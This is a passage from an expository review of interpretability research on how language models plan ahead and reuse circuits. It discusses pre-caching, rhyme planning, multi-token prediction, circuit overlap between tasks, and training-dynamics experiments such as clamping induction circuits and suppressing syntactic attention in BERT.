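To check this pattern across all the features, Rofin and colleagues had a language model label each description, counting a feature as formal if its description concerned code, mathematics, syntax or text structure. They then fitted a log-normal distribution to each group, treating the logarithm of $Q(w)$ as a bell curve. The standard deviation of the logarithm was 1.63 ± 0.03 for formal features and 1.23 ± 0.02 for the rest. A shift of one standard deviation therefore multiplies or divides $Q(w)$ by about 5.1 in the formal group and 3.4 in the other.

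Rofin and colleagues suggest that pre-caching is needed for tasks that resemble running a formal procedure, such as parsing code. For example, the model has to keep track of an open bracket until it closes. This could explain the high scores, but many of the lowest-scoring features are also code features. The "formal" label is also broad, since it covers the grammar of ordinary sentences.

Rofin and colleagues also used steering to test what the features do without relying on their descriptions. They added ten times a feature's direction to the residual stream at every token while the model wrote 64 short samples with no prompt. Features with high $Q(w)$ led to more code and punctuation than average, while features with low $Q(w)$ had no such effect. They also split the features by how much code each produced. The spread of $Q(w)$ was 1.479 in the upper half and 1.428 in the lower half, a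 much smaller difference than the one based on descriptions.

### Could predictable tokens produce the extreme scores?

A ratio can become very large because its denominator is very small. The filter doesn't prevent this, since it requires a minimum total effect but no minimum effect on the immediate prediction.

The KL divergence is tiny when the model is almost certain of a token. Suppose removing a feature doubles the odds against the most likely token. If that token originally had a probability of 99.99%, the divergence is about 0.00003. If it had a probability of 50%, the divergence is about 0.059, which is roughly 1,900 times as much.

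Suppose a feature doubles the odds against the likely token at two positions, the immediate one and a later one. If the immediate token was almost certain and the later one was a toss-up, $Q(w)$ is about 1,900. Swapping those two probabilities makes it about 0.0005. The same change can therefore put a feature at either end of the distribution, depending only on where the feature tends to be active.

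Code plausibly has more of these contrasts than ordinary prose. A closing bracket or the second half of a keyword may be almost certain, while the next variable name is hard to guess. This would spread code features towards both extremes even if the model didn't precompute more in code. The software licence feature also fits this explanation. Licences contain little formal reasoning, but many programs repeat the same wording, so a model can predict most of it almost perfectly.

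The highest scores are hard to explain as the tail of a smooth distribution. If a typical value is about 0.5, the top score is more than six standard deviations above it on the log scale, even using the wider curve for formal features. A log-normal distribution would almost never produce such a value among 14,565 features. Averaging the ratios over several texts makes the problem worse, because one text with a tiny denominator can dominate the average.

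How the feature is removed may also affect the scores. Rofin and colleagues describe replacing the residual stream with the autoencoder's reconstruction, leaving out the chosen feature. The reconstruction is never exact, so unless they compared the result with a reconstruction that kept the feature, each divergence also includes the effect of the reconstruction error.

A predictable token sends little gradient, so a high $Q(w)$ may correctly show that a feature receives almost no direct signal near the end of training. But the token may have been much less predictable when the model was learning the feature, so the direct signal could have built the feature and then faded as predictions improved.

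Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing code and prose features at positions where the model is equally certain of the next token. Dividing the summed later effects by the summed immediate effects, instead of averaging the ratios, would also reduce the influence of single texts. The Gemma results show that code features have unusually uneven effects on predictions, but without these checks, the results are weak evidence that code depends more on pre-caching.

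### Features that reveal future tokens

Wu and colleagues proposed that pre-caching may explain why researchers can read future tokens from a single residual stream vector. If it does, features with high $Q(w)$ should help most in reading those tokens.

Rofin and colleagues tested this by training linear maps on Gemma's residual stream, with separate maps for distances of up to five tokens. Each map turns the vector at one position into another vector, from which the model's own output layer predicts a later token. The researchers then measured how closely each autoencoder feature lined up with the directions each map used most, and compared this alignment with the feature's $Q(w)$.

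At every distance, features with higher $Q(w)$ tended to contribute less to predicting future tokens. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. The New York City feature in the Madison Square Garden example fits this reading.

The result supports only the claim that a linear readout of future tokens relies mostly on features that also help with the immediate prediction. It doesn't show that the model precomputes little. Each map takes only one position as input, while a precomputed feature may become useful only when the model combines it with later tokens. "A bracket is open" doesn't indicate which token comes four places later, but it helps the model once the contents of the bracket are complete. The maps were also trained on a varied text collection, so features that are active only in certain kinds of code would have helped them little. And if predictable tokens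 cause many of the extreme scores, the correlation is weaker evidence about pre-caching.

Language models may hold little information about distant tokens when processing ordinary text. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes on three large models to predict later tokens and found that accuracy fell steadily with distance. For the token eight places ahead, the probes did no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies. Studies of planning therefore often use tasks in which a later word constrains the text before it, such as writing a rhyme.

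### Planning a rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In the paper's best-known example, the model is given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the researchers had guessed that the model was writing word by word without much forethought.

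To test this, Lindsey and colleagues used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate the model's MLP layers. They found a feature for "rabbit" that was active before the model wrote the word. When they changed such features, the model ended the line with a different word and led up to it differently, which shows that it was using the features.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) developed simpler tests that work on many models. In *What's the plan?*, they report that steering a model's internal state can change the rhyme it produces or its answer to a question.

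Ma and Rui studied where in the text a model stores an upcoming rhyme. They compared models from three open families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model the first line of a couplet, such as one ending in "fright", and had it write a second line that rhymed. Probes could detect the upcoming rhyme at the line break. In the largest model of each family, they detected it much better there than at the first word of the second line.

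Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test whether the models used this information. They ran a model on two first lines with different endings, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the residual stream at one position from the second run into the first and checked whether the new line rhymed with "fear" instead of "fright". The table shows how often this worked when they replaced the residual stream in all layers at once.

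| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. Around layer 30, attention heads moved the rhyme from the last word to the line break, and later tokens read it there. Five heads accounted for most of this transfer. Patching their outputs changed the rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing the whole vector at the best single layer. These figures are rough because they come from only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is very large.

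In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B, the line break holds information about the rhyme that later positions hardly use. Pre-caching can't easily explain this, at least when the weights are near their final values, because later positions that hardly use a vector send little gradient back to it. Circuit sharing might explain it, if heads that fetch the rhyme at other positions also run at the line break. Or attention might carry the information there for an unrelated reason, a possibility Ma and Rui also consider.

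Patching changes which sound the next line rhymes with, so it doesn't show that Gemma-3-27B has chosen a particular word. The line break may hold only the constraint "rhymes with *fright*". The models that go back to the last word of the first line don't need a plan either, because they can work out the rhyme at the end of the second line.

### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter standard for planning. A model must have a representation of a future word that causes it to write that word later, which they call forward planning. The representation must also cause the model to write a context that suits the word, which they call backward planning.

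One study tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected noun, "accountant", requires "an", so the model has to anticipate the noun to choose the right article. All the models did well when the answer was "a", which is more common. The two smallest always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

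Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to find features for the upcoming noun, such as "accountant", at the word "is". Setting these features to zero made models less likely to choose "an" correctly, and multiplying them by five corrected many mistakes. The interventions had much weaker effects when they froze all the other features. This suggests that the "accountant" feature raises the probability of "an" partly by activating other features.

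The results for couplets were weaker. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the original rhyme's features at the end of the first line and added those of a different rhyme, the larger models produced the new rhyme in up to 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. But the words leading up to the rhyme didn't make the new rhyme easier to complete, so there was little sign of backward planning. The models seem to retrieve the rhyme mostly near the end of the second line, which agrees with Ma and Rui's results for Qwen3.

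Hanna and Ameisen also found features in the couplet experiments that promoted a specific upcoming word. When they used these features to steer models that were continuing children's stories, the larger models more often wrote a suitable phrase around the word, such as "in the night". Planning therefore increased with model size in these experiments, as the myopia gap did in the Pythia models, but such features were rare and planning remained mostly local.

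The "accountant" feature is a plan, but it also helps predict the next token, because at "is" a model without it can't reliably choose between "a" and "an". The loss on the article can therefore train the feature without any signal from later positions. Backward planning of this kind would give a fairly low $Q(w)$, because removing the feature changes the next word. A rhyme stored at a line break is a better candidate for pre-caching, because many words come between it and its main use. Even that feature could have a small direct use if it affects how the second line begins.

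### How far ahead the information reaches

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured planning without looking for a particular word or feature. They trained transformers the size of GPT-3 Small on an artificial grammar and on finding paths through graphs. They compressed all the hidden states in the prompt into one code from a limited set, and did the same for the final hidden state at each generated token. The mutual information between two codes is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

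In the grammar task, the prompt's code was most informative about the next token, and ten tokens later the mutual information had dropped to about a fifth of its initial value. In the path task, the mutual information stayed high for later steps. On short paths, the prompt was more informative about the second node between start and goal than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal.

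Each graph had two correct paths and one decoy. The prompt's code also contained information about the correct path the model didn't choose. It had 7.6 times as much mutual information with that path as with the decoy when the paths were short, and 1.45 times as much when they were long.

These results suggest that how far a model looks ahead depends on what the task requires. But mutual information isn't a causal test, so a high value doesn't mean that the model uses the information. The prompt and a later hidden state can also share information because both depend on the same graph. The codes discard much of the detail in the hidden states, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare values only within a single experiment.

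### Why a plan does not reveal its origin

Patching and steering show how a finished model uses a feature, but not why training produced it, because different training signals can lead to the same final weights, as they did in the one-weight model.

A rhyme feature at a line break could have several origins. The losses on later rhyming words may have trained the model to store it there, which would be pre-caching. The model may instead have learned a circuit that recognises the sound of a word because it was useful at other positions, and the circuit also runs at this one. Or the feature may have first helped predict the beginning of the next line, before later positions learned to use it. Patching the finished model could give the same result in all three cases.

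Training after pretraining may also encourage a model to plan. In ordinary pretraining, a model that fails to anticipate "accountant" still receives "an" in its input when it has to predict the noun. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this reduces the pressure to plan, and that reinforcement learning on the model's own output may increase it. When the model continues from its own text, a badly chosen article can lead to a worse ending and a lower reward. The plan in a commercial model such as Claude 3.5 Haiku may therefore come partly from training signals that none of the experiments on next-token prediction included.

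### Changing the signal with multi-token prediction

Developers can also change the pretraining objective itself. In multi-token prediction, the model has $k$ output heads, and each one predicts a token at a different distance. The loss at position $t$ is

$$\ell_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k} \ln p_m(x_{t+m} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

With $k = 1$, this is ordinary next-token prediction. After training, the model can still write one token at a time using only the first head.

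In ordinary training, the loss on $x_{t+2}$ reaches the residual stream at position $t$ only through attention. Multi-token prediction adds a route through the second prediction head at position $t$. A feature that helps predict $x_{t+2}$ but not $x_{t+1}$ therefore gets an immediate training signal, and even a myopically trained model could learn it. This signal differs from the one that produces pre-caching, because the second head must predict $x_{t+2}$ without access to $x_{t+1}$, while a later position that reads a precomputed feature has access to all the tokens in between.

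*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares next-token and two-token prediction on Bachmann and Nagarajan's star graphs. On graphs with two arms and five nodes per path, next-token models stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they had. Models trained to predict two tokens reached 100% with 500,000 examples.

This could simply mean that the extra head prevents the Clever Hans cheat. Huang and colleagues therefore built a binary tree task in which the path branches at every intermediate node, so the previous node no longer reveals the next one. Next-token models began to learn this task, but multi-token models still did better in most settings. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which true or false values must satisfy many conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% with one token to 87.5% with seven. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, it rose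 only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

Huang and colleagues also proved how the extra signal can help in a simplified two-layer transformer. The graph has two arms, and each path has a start, a middle node and a goal. The prompt lists the connections and ends with the goal followed by the start. To find the middle node, the model can use this circuit:

1. Where the goal appears in the list of connections, the first layer stores a copy of the preceding token, which is the middle node.
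2. At the end of the prompt, the first layer also copies the preceding token, which is the goal.
3. The second layer looks for the goal in the list and reads the middle node stored there.

Step 1 resembles the note "preceded by *cat*".

The second output head learns to predict the goal at the end of the prompt. In the simplified model, this head reads the first layer's output directly. Since the goal is always the preceding token, the loss trains the first layer to copy the token before the current one. Attention in this layer depends only on the distance between tokens, so the layer makes this copy at every position, including the goal's place in the list. The second layer can then learn to use the copy.

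Under the stop-gradient definition, this is circuit sharing, because the loss that trains the first layer never passes through the position in the list where the stored copy is needed. But in the finished model, patching that position would change the answer, just as it would if pre-caching had produced the copy.

When trained only on next-token prediction, the same model fails to learn the circuit, even though it can represent it. At the start of training, the second layer gives every position equal weight, so the first layer gets its signal through an average over all positions. The token just before the end of the prompt is the goal and never the middle node. Huang and colleagues prove that the gradient from the final prediction, which does reach earlier positions, initially pushes the first layer away from copying the preceding token, which the circuit needs it to do.

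The proof makes strong simplifying assumptions. The two layers are trained in separate phases, some weights are fixed, and the second head bypasses the second layer. In the usual design, all the heads read from the top of the same network, so their signals are less separate. Huang and colleagues still found similar attention patterns in a standard eight-layer transformer trained on larger star graphs, which suggests that the mechanism doesn't depend entirely on these simplifications.

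Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also compared the two objectives. On long paths, the multi-token model found a correct path 85% of the time, compared with 60% for the next-token model. But the researchers found no consistent difference in how far ahead the two kinds of model carried information. An extra training signal may therefore help a model learn a useful circuit without making it carry information further ahead in general.

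## Reuse between tasks and between stages of training

Pre-caching and circuit sharing both explain why a feature appears at a particular position in a sequence. A model can also use the same components for different tasks, and what it learns early in training can help or hinder what it learns later. These kinds of reuse need separate tests, because a head used for two tasks could have formed through any of the three parts of the gradient.

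### Two tasks with largely the same attention heads

To find out whether a language model handles every task with a new circuit, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared how GPT-2 Medium solves two tasks:

- In the name task, the model reads something like "Anna and Tom went to the lake. Tom gave a towel to" and should continue with "Anna".
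- In the colour task, the prompt describes three objects of different colours and asks for the colour of one of them. A solved example comes first.

They traced each circuit with path patching, a version of the activation patching used in the rhyme experiments. It copies a single head's output from one run into another and holds the other heads fixed, except for those whose response the researchers want to measure. Merullo and colleagues began with the heads that affect the prediction directly and worked backwards. The two circuits have similar steps:

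1. Induction heads and related heads detect that a name or an object has occurred before.
2. In the name task, inhibition heads use this information to turn attention away from the repeated name. In the colour task, content gatherer heads instead tell the last position which object the question is about.
3. Mover heads copy the selected name or colour into the prediction.

Of the 32 heads used in either circuit, 25 (78%) are in both. Only the name task uses the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head, which makes the token it attends to less likely. Only the colour task uses the three content gatherer heads.

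GPT-2 Medium preferred the right name in all 1,000 examples but chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time. It always named one of the three colours in the question, so its difficulty was choosing between them. The four heads found only in the name circuit help the model reject wrong options in the name task. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced these heads to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours, which raised accuracy on the colour task to 93.7% without causing any new mistakes.

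The researchers specified which colours were wrong when they changed the heads, so the gain doesn't mean that the model could have solved the task by itself. Part of the gain is also nearly automatic, because the negative mover head directly lowers the probability of the colours it attends to. Changing that head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. Changing only the three inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, which is more informative because these heads work mainly by redirecting other heads. The mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the name circuit.

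Other circuits in this model overlap much less. A circuit for choosing a year later than a given one had 18 components, of which four also belonged to the colour circuit and three to the name circuit. By the measure that gives 78% for the main comparison, those overlaps are about 10% and 7%. A circuit for naming capital cities had 16 components and shared four of them, all mover heads, with both the colour and name circuits.

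The overlap between the name and colour tasks also depends on the model. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task in two larger versions of GPT-2. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But five of the top ten name-task heads in GPT-2 XL played the same role in the colour task, though they weren't in its top ten. A larger model may have several heads that can do the same job, so it can use the same method for two tasks without relying on the same heads.

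### How much overlap is meaningful

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether shared components are a sign of a shared method. They studied six tasks, including addition, the name task and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the largest estimated effect on the answer. They defined a task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of its examples.

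They then removed each circuit by setting it to zero and measured accuracy on all the tasks. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses, on average, when its own circuit is removed than when another task's is. The table shows this gap in percentage points for two ways of estimating effects, EAP-IG and RelP. It also shows how much of the circuit for a typical example belongs to the task's common circuit.

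| Units | Method | Part of an example's circuit in the common circuit | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Single MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Single MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

When circuits are made of attention heads and MLP blocks, removing the addition circuit therefore hurts the model's performance on science questions about as much as removing the circuit for science questions does. Circuits made of neurons are much more specific to their tasks, but the neurons that matter mostly change from one example to the next.

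The circuits depended more on the method used to find them than on the task. Li and Subramani measured similarity with the Jaccard index, the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Under EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks had an average index of 0.56. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an index of 0.23.

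The size of the units can also force circuits to overlap. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of which are MLP blocks, so a circuit containing 10% of the components has about 23. MLP blocks made up more than nine tenths of each EAP-IG circuit in the two Gemma models. A 23-component circuit with that proportion would include at least 21 of the 26 MLP blocks, so any two such circuits would share at least 16, however different their tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text.

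These results don't refute Merullo and colleagues, who compared only attention heads, found low overlap on their control tasks and tested how the shared heads interact. Li and Subramani also cite Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), who found that similar string-editing operations have overlapping circuits that can be combined to perform more complex operations. But high overlap alone is weak evidence that a model uses the same method for two tasks.

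Researchers also need to know how much two circuits for a single task overlap. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that any two tasks in which Gemma-3-12B judged text shared about half or more of their circuit components. Circuits from two halves of the same task's data overlapped at least as much, so sampling noise didn't create the similarity between tasks. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared connections instead of components and found average Jaccard indices of only 0.30 to 0.66 between circuits for variants of a single task. An index of 0.5 between different tasks could therefore be close to the highest value the method can give.

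Two tasks can also share components because they have the same answer format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes this problem in its own comparison of a symbolic task and a natural-language task, which both end in "yes" or "no". The shared components might combine the evidence, or they might only produce the answer.

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) describes a more direct test, which checks whether one task's circuit can do another task. The researchers run the model on task A, keeping the normal activations only for connections in task B's circuit and replacing the rest with activations from a run on an altered input. They then divide the score by that of task A's own circuit. Two circuits could do well on this test even if they shared few connections.

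### Why overlap does not show that sharing helped learning

All these measurements describe a finished model, so they don't show how a shared head formed or whether sharing sped up learning. A mover head that serves both the name task and the colour task may have formed during training on text that resembles one of them, and the model may later have begun to use it for the other. It may also have formed during training on text that resembles neither. Two separate heads might have formed just as quickly. Sharing might even have slowed learning, because the same weights had to serve both tasks, as in the one-weight example with $x_2 = -2$.

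Low overlap between two tasks' circuits doesn't rule out a benefit either, because the model could use an early version of one circuit for both tasks and develop separate circuits later. To find out whether one task helped the model learn another, researchers have to train it with and without the first task.

In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) did this with tasks that a transformer must work out from examples in its input. Each sequence contains pairs of an input $x$ and an output $f(x)$, and the model predicts each output from its input and the pairs before it. In linear regression, for example, $f(x) = w \cdot x$, with a new random $w$ for every sequence. In the two-number parity task, every number in the input is 1 or −1, and the output is the product of two of them. The model has to use the examples to find out which two.

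When a transformer trains on one such task, its loss hardly changes for a long time and then drops quickly. The table gives the average number of training steps before this drop, for inputs of ten numbers.

| Tasks trained together | Linear regression | Quadratic regression | Two-number parity |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 35,600 | 17,100 | More than 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 13,800 | 9,900 | 26,500 |
| 3 | 4,800 | 5,100 | 6,600 |
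| 6 | 1,900 | 2,400 | 2,300 |

Every step used 64 sequences, divided equally among the tasks, so models that learned several tasks saw fewer examples of each one per step. A model trained only on linear regression needed about 2.3 million sequences to leave the plateau. When trained on five other tasks as well, it needed about 20,000 linear regression sequences, or about 120,000 sequences across all six tasks.

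The effect also appeared in Mamba and Hyena, two architectures that don't use ordinary attention, and in a simple language task. A model that had to learn from examples which of four words to select was still on the plateau after 180,000 steps. When it also trained on an easier version with two words, it left the plateau after 3,200 steps.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the tasks share a structure and that this structure is the hard part to learn. During the plateau, the model uses the examples to identify the kind of task but not the particular function, and it gives the best answer possible without identifying the function. The model leaves the plateau when it learns to use the examples fully, and training on several tasks may provide a better signal for this than training on one.

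To test the idea, Kim and colleagues trained a model on one task until it left the plateau, then switched it to another. It usually learned the second task much faster than a new model did. A control experiment makes it less likely that this is a general benefit of starting from trained weights instead of random ones. In the control, the models were first trained on a retrieval task that an induction head can solve. They trained for 50,000 steps or more, longer than the models trained on regression, yet they learned the other tasks hardly any faster than new models. The useful structure is therefore something more than an induction head, but Kim and colleagues could not identify it.

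The benefit can also be one-way. Training on sequences from randomly generated formal languages shortened the plateau for quadratic regression, but training on quadratic regression didn't shorten the plateau for those languages.

This is stronger evidence that one task helps another than any count of shared heads. But Kim and colleagues didn't compare the circuits that the trained models used for different tasks, so the experiment doesn't show which components the tasks share, or whether they still share them at the end of training. They also suggest that the variety of natural text may make language models easier to train for the same reason. That is plausible, but their evidence comes from small models trained on a few artificial tasks.

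### Supplying parts of an induction circuit during training

The experiments that switch between tasks also show that what a model has already learned can change how fast it learns something new. To find out which parts of a circuit delay the rest, researchers can supply one part ready-made and watch how the model learns the others. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, call this clamping. They compute the output a perfect version of the part would give and insert it into the network at every training step.

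The transformers in this experiment had two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLP layers. Each sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a query image of one of those characters. The model had to give the matching label. Labels were random in each sequence, so the model had to use the context, and an induction circuit is the natural solution.

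Only the prediction of the final label counted towards the loss, so the direct part of the gradient is zero at every position before the last. The breadcrumbs hypothesis therefore can't explain anything the model learns to record next to the earlier labels, which must come from pre-caching or circuit sharing.

The model first learned to guess between the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50% accuracy. After a long plateau, the loss dropped sharply and accuracy reached 99.99%. Singh and colleagues traced this jump to three parts of the circuit:

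- **The first layer** records at each label which image came before it.
- **Matching** in the second layer finds the label whose recorded image fits the query image.
- **Copying** moves that label into the prediction.

A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why three parts can produce a plateau. Suppose the three parts have strengths $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the circuit works only as well as their product. With a target of 1, the loss is

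$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = bc\,(1 - abc)$$

The second expression is how strongly training pushes $a$ upward. If all three strengths start at 0.1, this push is about 0.01, because improving one part helps little while the other two are weak. Fixing $c$ at 1 raises the push to about 0.1, and fixing both $b$ and $c$ at 1 raises it to 0.9. In the last case, $a$ approaches 1 quickly at first and then more slowly, without a plateau.

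Real training followed this pattern. The results below come from networks in which only one induction head was active.

| Parts supplied from the start | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the preceding token | About the same |
| The whole first layer | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
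| The first layer and copying | Nearly smooth |
| The first layer and matching | Smooth |

Supplying only attention to the preceding token barely helped (second row), which is surprising because researchers often use that attention to track how an induction head is forming. Copying turned out to be one of the parts that delay the others, though researchers had largely overlooked it because it seemed easy.

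Singh and colleagues also used clamping to explain how the data affect the timing of the drop. Adding more kinds of character slowed the learning of matching only, while adding more labels slowed the learning of copying only. Both changes delayed the full circuit, so the difference was visible only when they trained the parts separately.

Taking the first layer's weights from a finished network gave misleading results. The second layer learned much faster when those weights came from a network with the same initial weights than when they came from one with different initial weights, because each network stores the information along different directions. Singh and colleagues therefore inserted activations instead of weights. But their clamp for the first layer also keeps the recorded image separate from the rest of the residual stream, which makes the second layer's task a little easier than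 in a normal network.

Copying developed smoothly only when matching was perfect throughout training. When the researchers instead supplied perfect matching to each saved checkpoint of a normal run, copying still appeared to develop suddenly, because in a normal run it gets a strong training signal only once the other parts begin to work. Measuring only the checkpoints of a normal run would therefore have missed part of this result.

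*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) also found three essential parameters. The behaviour of its small transformer depended on 19 combined parameters, and three of these formed the induction head. Restricting training to those three made the head form slightly earlier. So in that model, the head didn't need any other parameters as temporary support.

Spare components can still speed up learning. Singh and colleagues found that every second-layer head could learn the task alone, but the network learned it sooner when all eight were active. After training, removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by only about 1%, because the others could take over. With only that head, accuracy was about 98%. Removing a head from a finished model may therefore have little effect even if that head can do almost the whole task alone or helped the network learn faster.

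### Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT

Clamping gives a model part of a circuit early. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) instead held back one kind of attention in BERT, a transformer trained to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. Some of BERT's heads specialise in grammatical relations, for example by attending from a verb to its object.

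In normal training, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Grammatical attention appeared suddenly at the start of this period. Soon afterwards, the model improved sharply on BLiMP, a test of whether a model scores the grammatical sentence in a pair higher than the ungrammatical one.

This order suggests that grammatical attention made the later improvement possible, but both could also have had a common cause. Across training runs with different random seeds, models with more grammatical attention were not better at grammar. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss:

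$$L = L_{\text{BERT}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(i, j)$$

Here $D(i)$ contains the words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the largest attention weight between words $i$ and $j$. A positive $\lambda$ penalises grammatical attention and a negative one rewards it.

With the penalty in place throughout training, the model showed neither the sudden rise in grammatical attention nor the later jump on BLiMP, and it ended with a higher loss than a normal model. Chen and colleagues conclude that grammatical attention is necessary for learning complex grammar. The experiment supports this, but the penalty also limits what the model can do on the test. A model that can't attend strongly from a verb to its object might fail even if it had learned the right rule. The attention may also help with predictions that have nothing to do with grammar.

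Removing the penalty partway through training avoids some of these problems. When Chen and colleagues penalised grammatical attention for only the first 3,000 steps, the model later did better than a normally trained one, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Continuing the penalty past about 6,000 steps harmed the model and kept grammatical attention from developing properly, even long after the penalty ended.

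The researchers explain this as competition between strategies. The models with the penalty showed an earlier sudden drop in loss, around step 6,000, which suggests that they had found another way to predict words. A short period of suppression may give this strategy time to develop alongside grammatical attention, while a long one may let it take over. The harm from late release is better evidence that timing matters than the failure under a permanent penalty, because models released late were free to learn grammatical attention afterwards. But the researchers inferred the alternative strategy mainly from the loss curve, so what the models learned instead is less certain.

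Rewarding grammatical attention lowered the loss early in training but led to a worse model later. Supplying a behaviour early therefore doesn't always help, even when the model eventually relies on it.

### When strategies or heads change during training

Two strategies can compete and still depend on some of the same parts. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), a small transformer first learns to find an answer from examples in its input. With much longer training, this ability can fade as a second strategy, which relies partly on information stored in the weights, replaces it. Because the two strategies share parts, training one can help the other form before the second takes over. When the query exactly matched one of the examples in the input, the second strategy lost its long-term advantage and the first persisted.

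Measuring overlap only at the end of this training would miss how the fading strategy helped, or was helped by, other strategies. It would also miss changes in which components carry out a surviving strategy. According to *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), the attention heads that implement an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm persists.

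Li and Subramani tracked how many components the circuits for different examples of a task had in common in OLMo-2-1B, an open model with published checkpoints. The overlap was highest during the first 32 billion tokens of training and fell afterwards. This doesn't show that the model changed its method, because it might have developed more heads that can do the same job, as in GPT-2 XL.

The attribution method may miss the signal that first built a feature if the model later moves that feature to another direction.

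### Comparison with blocked gradients and separate weights

All these experiments look for reuse, but each changes something different. The table also includes the two tests of reuse across positions.

| Test | What researchers change | What an effect shows |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic training | They block gradient from later losses to earlier positions | Later losses help the model learn through what later positions read |
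| Untied training | They give early and late positions separate weights | Learning at some positions affects what the model computes at others |
| Training on one task | They remove the other tasks' data | Learning the other tasks affects how fast the model learns this one |
| Clamping | They supply one part of a circuit | The missing part was delaying the rest |
| Suppression | They penalise a behaviour for some or all of training | Later learning depends on that behaviour or on what replaces it |
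| Circuit overlap | Nothing during training | Two tasks use the same components in the finished model |

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, every sequence contains only one task, and a transformer passes no information between sequences. Untying the weights, so that each task has its own, would therefore be the same as training a separate model for each task. So comparing joint and separate training tests the effect of sharing weights between tasks, except that the two also differ in the number of examples per step.

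Pre-caching between tasks in different sequences is impossible, so when one such task helps another, the help has to come through the shared weights. Attention connects positions in the same sequence, so pre-caching is possible there, which is why Rofin and colleagues also needed a model that was both myopic and untied.

Clamping and suppression don't separate the effects of pre-caching and circuit sharing. Singh and colleagues found that supplying the first layer's output made the rest of the circuit form faster, but this doesn't show how much either contributes when a normal model has to learn that layer itself. Myopic training can show that a model needs signal from later losses, but not which part of the circuit needs it.

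Combining clamping with myopic training could answer that question for Conditioned Majority. Researchers could give the myopic model the feature "the preceding token is A" at every position and train only the rest of the model. If it then learned the task, that would mean the blocked gradient had mainly prevented it from building that feature. If it still failed, the second layer must also have been unable to learn from what the earlier positions contained, and the placement of the stop-gradient would be a likely cause.
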